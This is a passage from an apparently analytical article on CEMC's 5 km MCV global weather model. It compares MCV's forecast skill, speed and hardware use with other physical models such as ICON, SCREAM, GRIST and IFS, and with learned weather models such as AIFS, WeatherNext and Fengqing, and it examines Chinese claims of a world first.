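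Chen told 郑 that the 12.5 km model predicts a typhoon's path reasonably well but underestimates its strength, which the 5 km model predicts better. This is plausible because the path depends mainly on winds over an area thousands of kilometres wide, which a coarse grid represents well. A typhoon's strongest winds blow in a ring around the eye that may be only 15 km thick. A 12.5 km grid has one or two points across that ring, and a 5 km grid has about three.

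Three points are still not enough to represent the ring properly. The shortest wave that a grid can hold has two points per wavelength, one on the crest and one in the trough. If the wave moves a quarter of its length, both points lie where its value is zero, and it disappears from the grid. Models also damp such short waves to keep the calculation stable. According to *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers* (2025), the smallest features that weather models typically represent well span 4 to 5 grid spacings. That is 50 to 63 km for a 12.5 km grid and 20 to 25 km for a 5 km grid. MCV's fourth-order method might represent somewhat smaller features than the average model, but its developers have not published a figure for the forecasting model.

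### A year of forecasts at 4.4 km

The best evidence on what a finer grid adds comes from ECMWF, which has run its model at 4.4 km every day since 2023 as part of Destination Earth, a European Commission programme. In *Evaluating km-scale simulations in Destination Earth*, Gascón Salvador, Maier-Gerber and colleagues compared these five-day forecasts from September 2023 to August 2024 with ECMWF's operational 9 km forecasts. The 4.4 km runs started from the operational analysis.

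In the 9 km forecasts, tropical cyclone winds were on average 12 to 15 knots (about 6 to 8 metres per second) too weak at every range up to five days. The 4.4 km forecasts started with almost the same error, but it shrank steadily and had nearly vanished by day 5. This supports Chen's claim about typhoon strength, but it also shows that the benefit takes days to develop. On the first day, the cyclone is still nearly as weak as in the analysis. According to ECMWF's *DestinE Weather-Induced Extremes Digital Twin improves the forecasts of tropical cyclones*, the 9 km model also considerably underestimated the strength of Hurricane Beryl in 2024, though it predicted the storm's early path well, and the 4.4 km model came closer.

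Forecasts of rain in the mountains also improved. Gascón Salvador and colleagues compared forecasts for day 4 with measurements from weather stations in rugged terrain. The 9 km model predicted too much rain where little fell and too little where a lot fell, and both errors were smaller at 4.4 km. The finer grid also gave fewer false alarms of extreme rain over small, steep islands such as Tenerife.

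The effect on ordinary weather was much smaller. Haiden and colleagues found that the 4.4 km forecasts of temperature and wind near the ground had errors only a few per cent smaller than the 9 km ones. At a height of about 1.5 km, temperature errors were only "starting to become smaller" in 2025. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that ECMWF's advisory committee saw more improvement in the 4.4 km scores after a model upgrade in November 2024. This suggests that some of the benefit of a finer grid appears only after developers improve the rest of the model.

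MCV should benefit similarly, since the step from 12.5 to 5 km is slightly larger than the one from 9 to 4.4 km. But ECMWF changed the grid of a model it had refined for decades, while CEMC is changing the grid and the model together. If MCV simulates clouds less accurately than CMA-GFS or starts from a worse estimate of the atmosphere, part of the gain could be lost. ECMWF's comparison also stopped at day 5, so it provides no evidence about days 6 to 10.

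### Storms too small for the grid and too large for the formulas

A 5 km grid represents features well only if they are at least 20 to 25 km wide, and the rising air in a thunderstorm is typically a few kilometres wide. The storm is also too large for a standard parameterization, which assumes that each grid square contains many small clouds whose combined effect is predictable. A column of rising air 3 km across covers about 7 square kilometres, which is less than 0.1% of a square 100 km wide, about 5% of one 12.5 km wide and 28% of one 5 km wide. A 5 km square may therefore contain one such column or none, and an average over many clouds describes neither case.

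Modellers therefore have to divide the simulation of convection between the grid and the formula. When ECMWF halved its grid spacing to 4.4 km, showers that formed over the sea still did not move far enough inland. Gascón Salvador and colleagues found that weakening or strengthening the air currents in the convection formula could help, but made some tropical forecasts worse. ECMWF later made fundamental changes to the formula in cycle 50r1 of its model, which allowed rain from the sea to reach further inland.

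CEMC has not published how MCV divides the work. 付 describes another change to the physics to suit GPUs, though the article does not name MCV. Jiang Qingu said the team replaced the many "if … then" rules in the code with smooth functions. One old rule made precipitation fall as rain above 0 °C and as snow below it. The new function changes gradually from snow to rain, with sleet in between. That is probably more realistic for sleet, but smoothing other thresholds could produce drizzle in air that should stay dry.

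### Errors in the starting state

A finer grid reduces the errors that the model adds during the forecast, such as those from mountains flattened by a coarse grid, but it does not remove the errors in the starting state, which grow because the atmosphere is chaotic. An error in the position of one thunderstorm changes the forecast winds around it, then the neighbouring storms and eventually the large weather systems.

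The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small features lose their predictability so quickly that observing them in ever finer detail extends forecasts by less and less. In the type of turbulence he considered, the time an error takes to spread to features twice as wide falls by about 37% with each halving of size. If an error takes one day to spread from features 1,000 km wide to features 2,000 km wide, it takes 0.63 days to spread from 500 to 1,000 km, 0.40 days from 250 to 500 km, and so on. The total never exceeds 2.7 days, however many smaller sizes are added. Representing every feature in the starting state accurately down to 31 km instead of 62 km, roughly the improvement that a 5 km grid makes possible, would add only about 2.4 hours. The real atmosphere does not follow this rule at every size, but the example shows why a finer grid alone is unlikely to extend useful forecasts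 from 8 days to 9.

Better data assimilation addresses these errors directly. CEMC's older method assumed that the errors in its short earlier forecasts were the same from day to day. According to 付, the centre replaced it with one that uses a set of parallel forecasts to estimate how uncertain the forecast is for each part of the atmosphere that day. Without a finer grid, this work produced the 3-hour gain in 2025, and the average error in typhoon positions forecast five days ahead fell by about 70 km. 付 does not give the original error, but ECMWF's average is slightly below 150 km at three days, so a 70 km reduction at five days is large.

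The two approaches also work together. In early tests, Gascón Salvador and colleagues found that the 4.4 km model could have predicted Hurricane Otis's very rapid strengthening off Mexico in 2023 if it had started from a finer analysis and relied less on the convection formula. A 5 km MCV that starts from a much coarser analysis would probably take the first days of each forecast to build up realistic storms, as ECMWF's model did.

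### One fine forecast or many coarser ones

A weather service can also use its computing time to run an ensemble of forecasts. If 5 of 15 forecasts bring a typhoon ashore near Shanghai, forecasters can put the risk at about one in three. A single forecast gives one landfall location without indicating how much to trust it.

Since the work rises with the cube of the fineness of the grid, the time needed for one 5 km forecast pays for a fair number of coarser ones:

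| Grid spacing | Forecasts for the same work |
|---|---|
| 5 km | 1 |
| 9 km | 6 |
| 12.5 km | 16 |
| 18 km | 47 |

At long range, the average of an ensemble is also more accurate than any one of its members, because averaging removes details on which the forecasts disagree. Suppose that 16 forecasts are equally good and that the real weather differs from each of them as much as they differ from one another. If each has an anomaly correlation of 0.6, their average has one of 0.76, and its typical error is 27% smaller. Real ensembles gain less because their members share the same model's faults. For comparison, ECMWF gained only a few per cent by halving its grid spacing. Averaging also explains part of the 11.0 useful days that 赵 reports for Fengqing. That figure is for an ensemble average, so it cannot be compared directly with MCV's single forecast.

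The ensemble's advantage over a single forecast is small in the first days, when its members still differ little. Averaging also weakens a typhoon that the members place in different positions, so forecasters must judge its strength from the individual forecasts. At 12.5 km, these would all tend to make the typhoon too weak, and running more of them would not help. One 5 km forecast may therefore be more useful than 16 coarser ones for predicting a typhoon's strength or heavy mountain rain two to five days ahead. For days 6 to 10, the ensemble is probably the better use of the same computer.

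ECMWF's choices are consistent with this. Its 4.4 km forecast stops at day 5, and it no longer runs a separate, finer single forecast for the full range. Haiden and colleagues note that the former high-resolution forecast is now identical to the ensemble's central member. In 2023 ECMWF refined the whole ensemble from 18 to 9 km, and the ensemble's skill reached a new high the following year. That upgrade took roughly eight times as much computing for the same number of members and included other improvements, so it does not show which option is better for the same amount of computing.

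CEMC might eventually be able to avoid the choice. Ensemble members need almost no communication with one another, so running more of them side by side reduces efficiency only slightly. The whole Sugon 8000 could in principle run 26 forecasts like the September one at once, producing a small 5 km ensemble in about an hour, if the other users gave up the machine and the storage could handle 26 times the output.

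## How the result compares with other physical models

Some Chinese reports called the September forecast a world first, but their claims differed. On the evening of the announcement, 三北 wrote that no model had previously computed a 10-day forecast at 5 km within an hour. By the next morning, IT之家 had broadened the claim in its headline, calling MCV the first model to reach a 5 km global grid at all, though its article kept the narrower wording.

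CEMC and Sugon made neither claim in their joint announcement. Sugon, Henan Daily and 焦 (2026), in *全球未来10天天气，多久能算出来？*, write that the run met the mainstream international standard for operational timing. 赵 places the model in the international "first tier", which could include other models. Even 三北 is inconsistent, describing China as ahead of Europe, America and Japan in one paragraph and as level with them in a later heading.

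The headline's claim of a first is off by about 18 years. According to *Kilometer-Level Coupled Modeling Using 40 Million Cores* (2024), Japanese researchers published global simulations at 7 km and 3.5 km in 2008, using the NICAM model on the Earth Simulator computer. ECMWF has computed a 4.4 km global forecast every day since 2023. The speed claim is harder to check because research groups report speed in different units.

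### Simulated days per hour

Modellers usually report how many days or years of weather a model computes in one day of real time. Multiplying a figure in years by 365 converts it to days, and dividing simulated days per day by 24 gives simulated days per hour. MCV's rate is 10 simulated days per hour.

The other models in the table are NICAM, China's GRIST, Germany's ICON, ECMWF's IFS, and SCREAM, from the US Department of Energy's E3SM project.

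| Model | Grid spacing | Hardware | Year | Published speed | Simulated days per hour | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCV | 5 km | 3,840 accelerators, Sugon 8000 | 2026 | 10 days in about an hour | 10 | Trial forecasts |
| ICON | 5 km | 256 GPU nodes, JUWELS Booster | 2022 | 0.58 years per day | 8.8 | Research |
| IFS with ocean | 4.4 km | 100 nodes, Levante | by 2025 | about 100 days per day | 4.2 | Research |
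| NICAM | 3.5 km | 40,960 CPU nodes, Fugaku | by 2025 | about 365 days per day | 15 | Research |
| SCREAM | 3.25 km | 32,768 GPUs, Frontier | 2023 | 1.26 years per day | 19 | Research |
| GRIST | 3 km | 34 million cores, Sunway | 2025 | 491 days per day | 20 | Research |
| GRIST | 1 km | 34 million cores, Sunway | 2025 | 181 days per day | 7.5 | Research |
| ICON with ocean | 1.25 km | 20,480 superchips, JUPITER | 2025 | 145.7 days per day | 6.1 | Research |
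| ICON with ocean | 1.25 km | 8,192 superchips, Alps | 2025 | 91.8 days per day | 3.8 | Research |

SCREAM is the clearest counterexample. E3SM reports that it ran a realistic simulation at 1.26 simulated years per day, or about 19 simulated days per hour. At that speed, 10 simulated days take about 31 minutes. The team achieved this in 2023 on a finer grid than MCV's and won a Gordon Bell Prize for it.

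The GRIST model reached a similar speed in China. *An AI-Enhanced 1km-Resolution Seamless Global Weather and Climate Model* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 491 simulated days per day at 3 km, or 10 days in 29 minutes. Zhang works at the Chinese Academy of Meteorological Sciences, which belongs to the same weather administration as CEMC. GRIST ran on the Sunway machine, which uses Chinese-designed processors, so MCV wasn't the first model to reach this speed on Chinese hardware either.

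The 5 km ICON figure, which Duan and colleagues take from earlier work, is the closest match to MCV's run. Four years earlier, ICON would have needed about 68 minutes for a 10-day forecast, slightly longer than MCV but within the American limit of 85 minutes.

*Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for ICON at 1.25 km, NICAM and the IFS. ICON would take 99 minutes to simulate 10 days on JUPITER, in Germany, and 157 minutes on Alps, in Switzerland. Both runs are slower than MCV's, but ICON's grid is four times finer, which requires about 64 times as much work.

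### What the speeds leave out

The research teams timed short runs. In the 1.25 km benchmark, ICON took about 74 seconds to simulate three hours of weather on JUPITER. Klocke and colleagues excluded startup time, and the model wrote no results during the run. They argue that neither would matter much in a long run, because the model starts only once and separate processes can write the results while it continues. That is reasonable, but slow storage, hardware failures and uneven weather could also disrupt a full 10-day forecast over an hour of computing. MCV completed all 10 days, and its time probably includes writing the results.

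The number of layers differs even more. SCREAM has 128, ICON 90 and GRIST 30, while CEMC hasn't published MCV's. With 90 layers, GRIST would need about three times as much computation, and its speed at 3 km would fall from 20 days per hour to about 7. Duan and colleagues compared the effects of layers and grid spacing in simulations of the extreme rain that followed Typhoon Doksuri in northern China in July 2023. A 1 km run with 30 layers reproduced the rain better than a 3 km run with 60. They conclude that a finer grid matters more than extra layers, though one storm is weak evidence for a general rule.

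GRIST's fastest runs also depended on a neural network, which replaced most of the parameterizations with calculations much better suited to the processor. For radiation, the network needs about twice as many operations as the usual formula but runs at 74 to 84% of the processor's peak speed instead of 6%. Duan and colleagues trained the network on 5 km simulations averaged to a 30 km grid, and they call its use on finer grids "theoretically problematic". They checked its rainfall at 1 km over only three hours. The speed of 491 simulated days per day therefore shows how fast such a program could run, but not whether this version could produce a usable 10-day forecast.

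GRIST also ran at 1 km with ordinary parameterizations, full 64-bit arithmetic, or both. These three slower combinations ran at 104 to 136 simulated days per day, or 4.3 to 5.7 per hour. That is still fast for such a fine grid, so the neural network alone doesn't explain GRIST's place in the table.

Precision accounts for part of the difference. GRIST's fast version uses 32-bit numbers wherever accuracy allows. Using them everywhere made the results unacceptably inaccurate, and the terms for gravity and pressure differences were especially sensitive to lower precision. MCV would probably need 64-bit numbers for those terms too.

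"Grid spacing" also means different things in different models. The cells of GRIST's "1 km" grid are 1.5 to 1.9 km apart, and those of its "3 km" grid are 2.9 to 3.8 km apart. SCREAM moves the air on a 3.25 km grid but computes its parameterizations, including clouds and radiation, on a 4.875 km grid, which is hardly finer than MCV's.

Including an ocean model slowed ICON only slightly. Each superchip combines a CPU with a GPU. Klocke and colleagues ran the atmosphere and land on the GPUs and the ocean on the CPUs, which would otherwise have been mostly idle. They divided the work so that the ocean calculations always finished first and never delayed the atmosphere. The small slowdown came mainly from the CPU and GPU sharing a limited supply of power.

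MCV looks best when the models are compared by the share of the computer they used. SCREAM, GRIST and the larger ICON run each used more than four-fifths of one of the world's largest computers, and a weather service could not expect to have such a machine almost to itself four times a day. MCV used less than 4% of the Sugon 8000, which a weather service could realistically reserve.

### Speed per accelerator

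A fair comparison of speed per accelerator has to account for grid spacing. The work is inversely proportional to the cube of the spacing, so multiplying a speed at Δ*x* km by (5/Δ*x*)³ gives the equivalent speed at 5 km. Klocke and colleagues use the same rule to convert other models' speeds to 1.25 km. SCREAM's 19.1 simulated days per hour at 3.25 km converts to 19.1 × (5/3.25)³, or about 70 simulated days per hour at 5 km.

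| Run | Days per hour, converted to 5 km | The same per 1,000 accelerators | Columns per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCV, Sugon 8000 | 10 | 2.6 | 5,300 |
| SCREAM, Frontier | 70 | 2.1 | 1,500 |
| ICON, JUWELS Booster | 8.8 | 8.6 | 20,000 |
| ICON, JUPITER | 389 | 19 | 16,400 |
| ICON, Alps | 245 | 30 | 41,000 |

MCV comes out slightly ahead of SCREAM, but SCREAM spread its grid much more thinly across its chips, which wastes much of each chip's capacity. This effect was strong in ICON. On JUPITER, going from 2,048 to 20,480 superchips made the 1.25 km model only 4.5 times faster, so each chip did less than half as much work in a given time. Klocke and colleagues found that about 10,800 columns were too few to keep one of these GPUs fully busy, and MCV had half that number per accelerator. On fewer accelerators, MCV would probably take longer but use each one more efficiently.

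The JUWELS Booster run avoids the conversion, since it used the same grid spacing as MCV and ran at nearly the same speed. The run used 1,024 Nvidia A100 GPUs, a type introduced in 2020, with four in each node. Each A100 did about 3.3 times as much work as one of Sugon's accelerators. Part of the gap must come from the larger share of the globe that each A100 held. The rest could come from the chip, the program or the number of layers, but the published figures are not enough to separate these effects.

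Newer chips would widen the gap. With a 10 km grid and an ocean, ICON simulated 798 days per day of computing on 160 superchips, or 33 per hour. Assuming perfect scaling, four times as many chips should run it at half that speed on a 5 km grid. By this estimate, 640 superchips, one-sixth as many chips as MCV used, would simulate 17 days per hour and finish a 10-day forecast in 36 minutes.

On conventional processors, the numerical method matters as much as the hardware. According to Duan and colleagues, an earlier version of GRIST running at 5 km on 30,720 CPU cores simulated 0.07 years per day of computing. At that speed, a 10-day forecast would take 9.4 hours, or about 290,000 core-hours. Jiang Qingu's estimate for MCV, about 200,000 CPU-hours, is close to that if "CPU" means a single core. If it means a 16-core chip, MCV would need 11 times as many core-hours as GRIST, which is hard to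 believe of a model designed for efficiency.

At 5 km resolution, the IFS needs about a tenth of the core-hours that Jiang estimates for MCV. On 100 of Levante's standard nodes, each with two 64-core CPUs, the IFS simulates about 100 days per day at 4.4 km, including the ocean. A 10-day run therefore takes about 2.4 hours on 12,800 cores, or 31,000 core-hours, which converts to about 21,000 at 5 km.

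Much of the difference probably comes from the time step. Like GRAPES, the IFS traces air back to its starting point, so it can take steps of minutes instead of the 9 seconds MCV probably uses, but this requires communication across the whole machine. The IFS also needs less computation because it uses the hydrostatic approximation. CEMC has chosen a method that needs more computation at 5 km because it expects the method to work better at 3 km and 1 km. On today's grids, a centre with an efficient older model can get a similar forecast from a much smaller computer.

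### Forecasts in daily service

Both 三北 and IT之家 base their claim of Chinese leadership on a comparison with the resolution of operational systems, which they give as 9 km for ECMWF and 13 km for both the American GFS and Germany's ICON. In an article of 12 October 2026, Li Xingliang of CEMC told 陶 that the figures were 9 km for ECMWF and 12.5 km for the United States, and that the main centres would all move towards 5 km next.

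三北 holds MCV to a different standard than other models. It acknowledges that other groups have run global models at 1 to 4 km, naming a German model at 1 km and an American one at 3 km, but excludes them because they are not operational. MCV wasn't operational either. SCREAM and several others were ahead of it among test runs, while China's model in daily service is CMA-GFS at 12.5 km, about level with the American and German models and behind ECMWF.

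In May 2025, India launched the Bharat Forecast System, an operational global model with a grid spacing of about 6 km, finer than 9 km. If MCV entered service at 5 km, its grid would still be finer than India's, but by much less than the Chinese reports suggest.

ECMWF's 4.4 km forecasts for Destination Earth are harder to classify because they run every day and use a finer grid than MCV, but are separate from the centre's operational forecasts and stop at day 5. At the speed Klocke and colleagues give for the IFS with an ocean, five days would take about 1.2 hours on 100 Levante nodes. ECMWF runs the daily forecasts on other computers, so their actual running time may be quite different.

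A weather centre may run its operational forecasts on a coarser grid than its computers could handle. ECMWF's main forecast is an ensemble of 51 members at 9 km. By the cube rule, the same computing time would be enough for nearly nine forecasts of the same length at 5 km, but ECMWF uses it to measure uncertainty. Similarly, Germany's weather service makes its daily forecasts at 13 km with a version of ICON, the model that researchers have run at 1.25 km.

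MCV may still be the first model that a national weather service has developed for daily use, run for a full 10 days on a 5 km grid in about an hour, and checked on a batch of forecasts. SCREAM is a climate research model, ICON's fast runs were short benchmarks, and the Destination Earth forecasts cover only five days. However, none of the Chinese reports describes a search for other candidates, and a record that depends on so many conditions is weak evidence of who leads the field. The joint announcement's more modest claim, about operational timing, is safer.

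If CEMC puts MCV into daily service before another centre reaches 5 km for the full 10 days, it will have the finest grid of any operational global forecast of that length, which would be a simpler and more important record.

### The 3 km test

The team has also run MCV on a 3 km grid, similar in spacing to those of SCREAM, NICAM and the coarser GRIST runs. Sugon and Henan Daily say the test is complete, but 赵 could mean that work on it was continuing. 陶 calls the test a first, which can only mean a first for MCV.

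None of these articles gives the test's speed, the number of accelerators or the length of the simulation, which may have covered 10 days of weather or only a few hours. According to 三北, the test verified that there is room for expansion on Chinese accelerators. It does show that the program can handle a grid with nearly three times as many columns. But judging whether the computer can run such a model fast enough requires at least two timings with different numbers of accelerators, to show how the speed changes as they are added.

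Based on a rough estimate from the September forecast, a 10-day forecast at 3 km would take about 4.6 hours on the same 3,840 accelerators, or 2.2 simulated days per hour. It might run slightly faster, because each accelerator would hold about 14,800 columns and spend a smaller share of its time on communication. Meeting the American limit of 85 minutes would take at least 12,500 accelerators, an eighth of the Sugon 8000. To match SCREAM's speed at 3.25 km, MCV would need at least 26,700 accelerators, and probably many more, since each would hold only about 1,800 columns.

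## Learned weather models that take minutes

A learned weather model can compute a 10-day forecast in about a minute on one chip, and the best ones now beat physical models on most standard scores. CEMC still has good reasons to run its physical model, MCV, for an hour on 3,840 accelerators. MCV computes the whole depth of the atmosphere on a 5 km grid, which neither ECMWF's nor Google's learned model does. Learned models also depend on physical models for most of their training data, and usually for each forecast's starting state.

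### How a neural network makes a forecast

A learned model replaces the equations of physics with one very large formula fitted to past weather. If *x*(*t*) stands for the state of the atmosphere at time *t*, the forecast is

*x*(*t* + 6 h) = *F*(*x*(*t*), *x*(*t* − 6 h))

where *F* is the neural network. The earlier state helps because it shows how the weather has been changing. The program then feeds the result back in as the newest state and computes the next six hours, so a 10-day forecast takes 40 rounds.

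The formula contains many millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means finding good values for them. Suppose a network had a single weight *w* and predicted that a temperature *d* degrees above normal would be *w* × *d* degrees above normal six hours later. If the past data contain one case where the temperature went from 10 degrees above normal to 8 above in six hours, and another where it went from 5 below to 4 below, then *w* = 0.8 fits both. With millions of weights no exact fit exists, so the program repeatedly compares the network's forecasts with what happened and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

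The past data usually come from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF made the most widely used one, ERA5, by running one version of its physical model and data assimilation over decades of old observations, which gave a complete state of the atmosphere for every hour. According to ECMWF's model card, *AIFS ENS v2*, the centre trained its learned ensemble on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022, about 64,000 six-hour steps, and then adjusted it on more recent analyses. Training took about a week on 32 GPUs, or 5,400 GPU-hours. Two MCV runs like the one in September take more accelerator time than that, although ECMWF's chips are probably much faster.

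A network can take six-hour steps because it does not follow each sound wave from one grid point to the next. AIFS and Google's models first condense the grid data onto a coarser mesh. Many layers then exchange information between mesh points, and a final part converts the result back to the grid. A jet stream of 100 metres per second carries air more than 2,000 km in six hours, and information can travel that far across the mesh in a single round of exchange.

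### Speed and detail

Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its WeatherNext Cyclones model computes a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one TPU, Google's AI chip. Google's *WeatherNext 2* reports the same time per forecast for a closely related model. The September run of MCV used about 230,000 accelerator-minutes to compute a 10-day forecast.

Much of that gap comes from the difference in detail. WeatherNext Cyclones uses data on a 28 km grid, and by the cube rule MCV would do about 1/176 of the work at that spacing. Reducing an assumed 90 layers to the 13 levels that Google's newest model predicts would cut the work by another factor of seven. MCV would then need about 190 accelerator-minutes, still far more than one. It would also take about 17,000 steps to cover the ten days, while the network takes 40. Each network step involves much more arithmetic, but most of that is matrix multiplication,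 which AI chips do fastest.

The table compares MCV with two learned systems in daily use.

| System | Grid spacing | Each run | Published time and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS ENS v2 (ECMWF) | About 31 km, 14 levels | 51 forecasts of 15 days, four times a day | No running time in the model card |
| WeatherNext 3 (Google) | 25 km aloft, 10 km for most surface values, 5 km for two of them | 64 forecasts, every hour | Up to an hour allowed for running and delivery |
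| MCV (CEMC) | 5 km | One forecast of 10 days, in tests | About an hour on 3,840 accelerators |

Google describes WeatherNext 3, released in August 2026, as having a resolution of "up to" 5 km. Only temperature and dew point (a measure of humidity) two metres above the ground are forecast at that resolution. Wind near the ground, rain and cloud are on a 10 km grid, and everything higher up is on a 25 km grid with 13 levels. The model runs 24 times a day. Four of those runs cover 15 days, and the other 20 cover 48 hours.

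The 5 km values also come from a different method. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, explain that a separate part of the network learned from weather stations how temperature depends on factors such as elevation and whether a place is on land or at sea, so it can give a temperature for any point on Earth. This works well for forecasting that a valley will be colder than the slope above it, but it does not simulate the air flowing down that slope. *Vernier* (2026) describes a learned model that uses observations to estimate surface weather at scales below a kilometre, and scores its output at points 100 metres apart.

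### Fengqing and the demonstration programme

China's weather administration develops learned models alongside MCV. *中国の気象AIが新たなスピードを実現* (人民網日本語版, 2026), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, lists a family of them, including Fenglei for the next few hours, Fengqing for the short and medium range, Fengshun for the following weeks and seasons, and Fengyuan, which forecasts directly from observations. Wang Yaqiang, who heads the AI institute of the Chinese Academy of Meteorological Sciences, said that calculations that once took hours now take minutes, and that a trained model can run on one computer with a powerful GPU. This makes the models easy to export. An early-warning system that includes Fengqing and Fengshun already operates in Pakistan, Ethiopia and several other countries.

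赵 reports that before Fengqing's operational review in October 2026, the developers tested the ensemble version on dates from January 2025 to August 2026 that they had not used in training. Its average forecast of 500 hPa height stayed useful for 11.0 days. Some of its ensemble scores were better than those of ECMWF's physical and learned ensembles. 赵 does not give the scores, the grid spacing or the running time.

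The twenty-month test is long enough to cover every season, unlike the winter result that CEMC has mentioned for MCV. But the review was not fully independent, because its experts came from eight organisations, four of which, including Sugon, had helped to develop the system. ECMWF also replaced its learned ensemble with a better version in May 2026, so Fengqing was compared with the older version for most of the test period.

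On 17 October the National Supercomputing Internet, which also took part in the work, announced that Fengqing had entered operation and that its overall performance surpassed that of ECMWF's learned ensemble, according to 观点新媒体's *风清AI气象预报系统V1.0投入运行 全球有效预报时效达11天* (2026). The day before, 赵 had written only that "some" scores were better and that the system met the conditions for entering operation. Without the scores themselves, it is better to rely on 赵's narrower claims.

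CMA also runs a programme to compare learned models from different developers. Its second round, which opened on 5 June 2026, has separate tracks for forecasts of up to 3 hours, up to 15 days, and 15 to 60 days ahead. In a report on the launch, 赵 writes that too few AI models are used in daily forecasting and that the field lacks common standards. The organisers give every team the same kinds of data, including radar images, satellite data and a Chinese reanalysis, and collect the forecasts centrally for checking. This round is the first to assess ensembles and estimates of uncertainty, and the first open to teams worldwide. The National Supercomputing Internet, which publicised MCV, also supplies computing power for these models, which compete with MCV.

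A central check like this is more convincing than a developer's own test because it scores every team in the same way on the same dates. CEMC could enter MCV's forecasts in a similar comparison, which would settle much of the uncertainty about their quality.

### Where learned models lead

The first successful learned models produced a single forecast, and their developers trained them to minimise squared error, which encourages blurred forecasts. Suppose a town will get either 40 mm of rain or none, with equal chances. Forecasting 40 mm gives a squared error of 0 or 1,600, which averages 800. Forecasting 20 mm always gives 400, so training pushes the network towards 20 mm, even though that amount will not fall. ECMWF still trains the single-forecast version of AIFS this way, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025).

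The newer ensembles avoid much of the problem by training on a different score, the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For each place it is

CRPS = (average distance between forecasts and outcome) − ½ × (average distance between pairs of forecasts)

and lower is better. If two forecasts give 0 and 40 mm and 40 mm falls, the first average is 20. The second is also 20 when each forecast is compared with itself as well as with the other, so the score is 20 − 10 = 10. Two forecasts of 20 mm each would score 20. The score therefore rewards a set of sharp, differing forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. To produce them, the program feeds random noise into the network, with different noise for each forecast. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* notes that each step then takes a single pass through the network, whereas an earlier type of learned ensemble, based on diffusion, needed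 many.

Google reports that its 2024 diffusion model beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on more than 96% of the measures tested, and that WeatherNext 2 improved on that model by 10 to 20%. Rasp and colleagues tested WeatherNext 3 on the whole of 2024, using a version trained only on data through 2023. Its CRPS for the upper air was about 5% better than that of WeatherNext 2, which means it can forecast about six hours further ahead at the same quality. Physical models have traditionally gained a day per decade, or 2.4 hours a year. Google gained its six hours in little more than a year, about twice that rate.

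Rasp and colleagues also compared live forecasts from WeatherNext 3 and AIFS ENS v2 for six weeks in July and August 2026. WeatherNext 3 was about 10% better in the upper air during the first forecast week. The sample is small, but Google reports that Brightband, a company that independently tracks live forecasts, also ranks WeatherNext 3 first among global models.

Near the ground, WeatherNext 3's gains depend heavily on which observations are used to check the forecasts. At airport weather stations that the developers had kept out of the training data, its temperature errors were up to 40% smaller than those of ECMWF's physical ensemble at short range. That is a strong result, but the test corrected the ensemble's output only for height, while weather services usually correct a physical model's output with local statistics before publishing it. For rain, the error fell by up to 60% against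 a satellite product, 30% against American radar and 10% against rain gauges. The radar and gauge figures are better guides to the model's advantage because it had trained on the satellite product.

Learned models also forecast conditions beyond the atmosphere. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that its errors in ocean wave height are about 10% smaller than those of ECMWF's physical system, and that its forecasts of snow cover are also better.

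### Extremes, rain and typhoons

A model fitted to past weather may fail on weather with no precedent. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues compared ECMWF's physical model with the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physical model had smaller errors at nearly every forecast range. The learned models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. A network's training data contains few or no examples of 45 °C heat, whereas the equations of motion hold at that temperature just as they do at 35 °C.

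All three of these learned models produce single forecasts, so they are prone to the blurring described above. An ensemble is more likely to include a rare event in at least one of its forecasts, and it can be very large because each learned forecast takes little computing. Google DeepMind increased its cyclone ensemble from 50 forecasts to 1,000 in 2026 to capture events such as the very rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa in 2025. If an event has a 1% chance, a perfect ensemble of 50 misses it about 60% of the time, and one of 1,000 almost never does. But more forecasts cannot help if the network gives the event almost no probability, and only a test on new records would show whether it does.

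There is less evidence on heavy rain. Rasp and colleagues scored rain only up to a threshold of 4 mm in six hours, because heavier falls are too rare to give reliable scores, and they leave extreme rain to future work. Rain at that rate would total 16 mm in a day, about a third of China's threshold for a rainstorm. WeatherNext 3's largest gains were in distinguishing light rain from no rain. Its results therefore don't refute Chen Qiying's argument that a 5 km grid improves forecasts of downpours.

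Even ECMWF's 9 km analyses make the winds around a typhoon's eye too weak, and a learned model that only reproduced those analyses would do the same. Google therefore also trained its network on a historical archive of each storm's position, central pressure and highest wind. The network predicts the highest wind directly as a number, which does not have to match the winds on its grid. Google DeepMind concludes that accurate intensity forecasts do not need very fine grids, and Google says its track and intensity forecasts improve on existing methods by a full day.

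This weakens one of the main arguments for a 5 km model. If forecasters only need to know how strong a typhoon will be, a learned model may predict this sooner and more accurately. A physical model is still better at predicting what the storm does as it crosses a coast, such as how the wind funnels between hills and where the rain falls on their slopes. WeatherNext 3's forecasts of a storm's strength and size also differ too little from one another, so forecasters who took them at face value would be too confident.

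### Good scores with the wrong physics

MCV conserves the mass of the air because its program balances the flow between cells. A neural network is not guaranteed to conserve mass unless its developers build in that constraint. Small errors in mass matter little over a few days if the temperature and wind are right, but they can matter to users who calculate other quantities from the forecast, such as the flow of moisture into a river basin.

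A fault in an earlier version of AIFS shows that ordinary scores can miss such problems. Air rises near the equator and sinks further north and south, a pattern called the Hadley circulation. Clare and colleagues found that AIFS 1.1 made the vertical winds in this circulation too strong at the top of the atmosphere. Version 2 forms the circulation correctly, but this did not improve its usual scores.

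ECMWF now also forces the ensemble's output to stay within physical limits, for example by ruling out negative rainfall. This removed some of the false drizzle that the first version produced. Such limits are easy to add, but they correct each quantity separately and do not make wind, pressure and temperature consistent with one another.

### Why weather centres keep their physical models

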